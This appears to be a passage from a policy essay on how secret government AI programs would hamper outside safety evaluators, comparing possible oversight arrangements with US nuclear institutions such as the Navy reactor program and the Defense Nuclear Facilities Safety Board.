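Secrecy would hinder outside evaluators more than government ones. Government specialists can test for dangers that private companies are not allowed to study in detail. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, for example, has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting to learn whether they reveal dangerous nuclear information. But outside experts need clearances to examine a classified program, and noncitizens generally can't get them. Staff who publish a warning about the program could go to prison. Even a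 summary as limited as the one METR and Redwood released in October might be kept secret.

China already regulates generative AI, but its rules would probably not cover a secret state program. Its 2023 regulations require security assessments for certain services offered to the public. They do not cover organizations that develop models without offering them to the public.

Secret programs can have strong safety authorities of their own. The US Navy has run nuclear reactors since the 1950s and says it has never had a reactor accident. The head of its reactor program serves for eight years, longer than most officials who might press for a faster schedule. But the Navy built this system over decades of routine operation, and a crash program would have to create something similar in months.

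Governments can also give outside reviewers clearances. In 1988 Congress set up the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose staff can inspect American nuclear weapons plants. The board can't order changes, but the energy secretary has to respond to its recommendations. Congress created it more than 40 years after the Manhattan Project, when the plants had already contaminated large areas. A similar board for AI would have to start work while a restraint agreement was still in force, so that its members knew the models and the people before a rush began.
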